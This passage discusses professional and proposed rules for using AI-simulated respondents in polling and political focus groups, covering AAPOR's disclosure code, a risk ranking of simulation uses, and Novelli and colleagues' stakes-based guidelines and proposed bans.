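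The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) regulates how honestly researchers report AI-generated responses more than whether they use them. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, allows researchers to generate responses with AI but not to call them "participants" or to describe the data as a "poll" or "survey". Pollitics' term "virtual polling" would break this rule. Researchers must also disclose how they generated the responses, how many humans answered and how the AI's work was checked.

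Rothschild and colleagues, whom AAPOR commissioned to advise on AI, rank three uses of simulated respondents by risk. The safest is testing a questionnaire before people take it, for example to find a question that sends respondents in a loop. Filling gaps in human data is riskier, especially for groups with few or no real respondents. Replacing human respondents is the riskiest. They also object to the term "synthetic sample" because no sampling takes place.

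Novelli and colleagues offer the most detailed rules, though they wrote them for political parties. A party should first ask what a focus group is for. If it wants to understand how people form and defend their views, it needs a human group, however low the stakes. If it wants to compare messages or test how a plan might go wrong, it may use simulations on conditions that become stricter as the stakes rise:

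| Purpose | Internal brainstorming | Limited, reversible decisions | High-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand how people form their views | Human group | Human group | Human group |
| Compare messages or stress-test a plan | Invented personas are acceptable | Personas based on real data, preferably with a human check | Data-based personas with a human check, then tests on real people before going ahead |

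In their invented example, a party uses simulations to narrow down its campaign messages and relies on real people's responses for the final decision. In the simulation, the first of three messages does best, but real swing voters respond more strongly to the second. The party then uses a simulation to look for possible attacks on the second message, rewrites it and tests it on people again.

Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, fine-tuning messages to discourage particular groups from voting, and optimising disinformation. The first ban may be too broad, since parties have long studied their opponents' supporters, and criticism of an opponent can be accurate. The other two are easier to defend. Novelli and colleagues accept that stating the bans does not enforce them, but hope that naming the practices will at least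 make it easier to hold parties to account.

These rules would apply unevenly to AI developers. A vendor that follows AAPOR's code has to explain its methods to a developer that buys its results, but a developer that simulates the public with its own model, for its own use, has no one to disclose its methods to. Some of the safeguards that Novelli and colleagues propose would fit this case better. One team would commission the simulation and another would interpret it, someone inside the organisation could demand a human study, and an outsider would audit high-stakes decisions.
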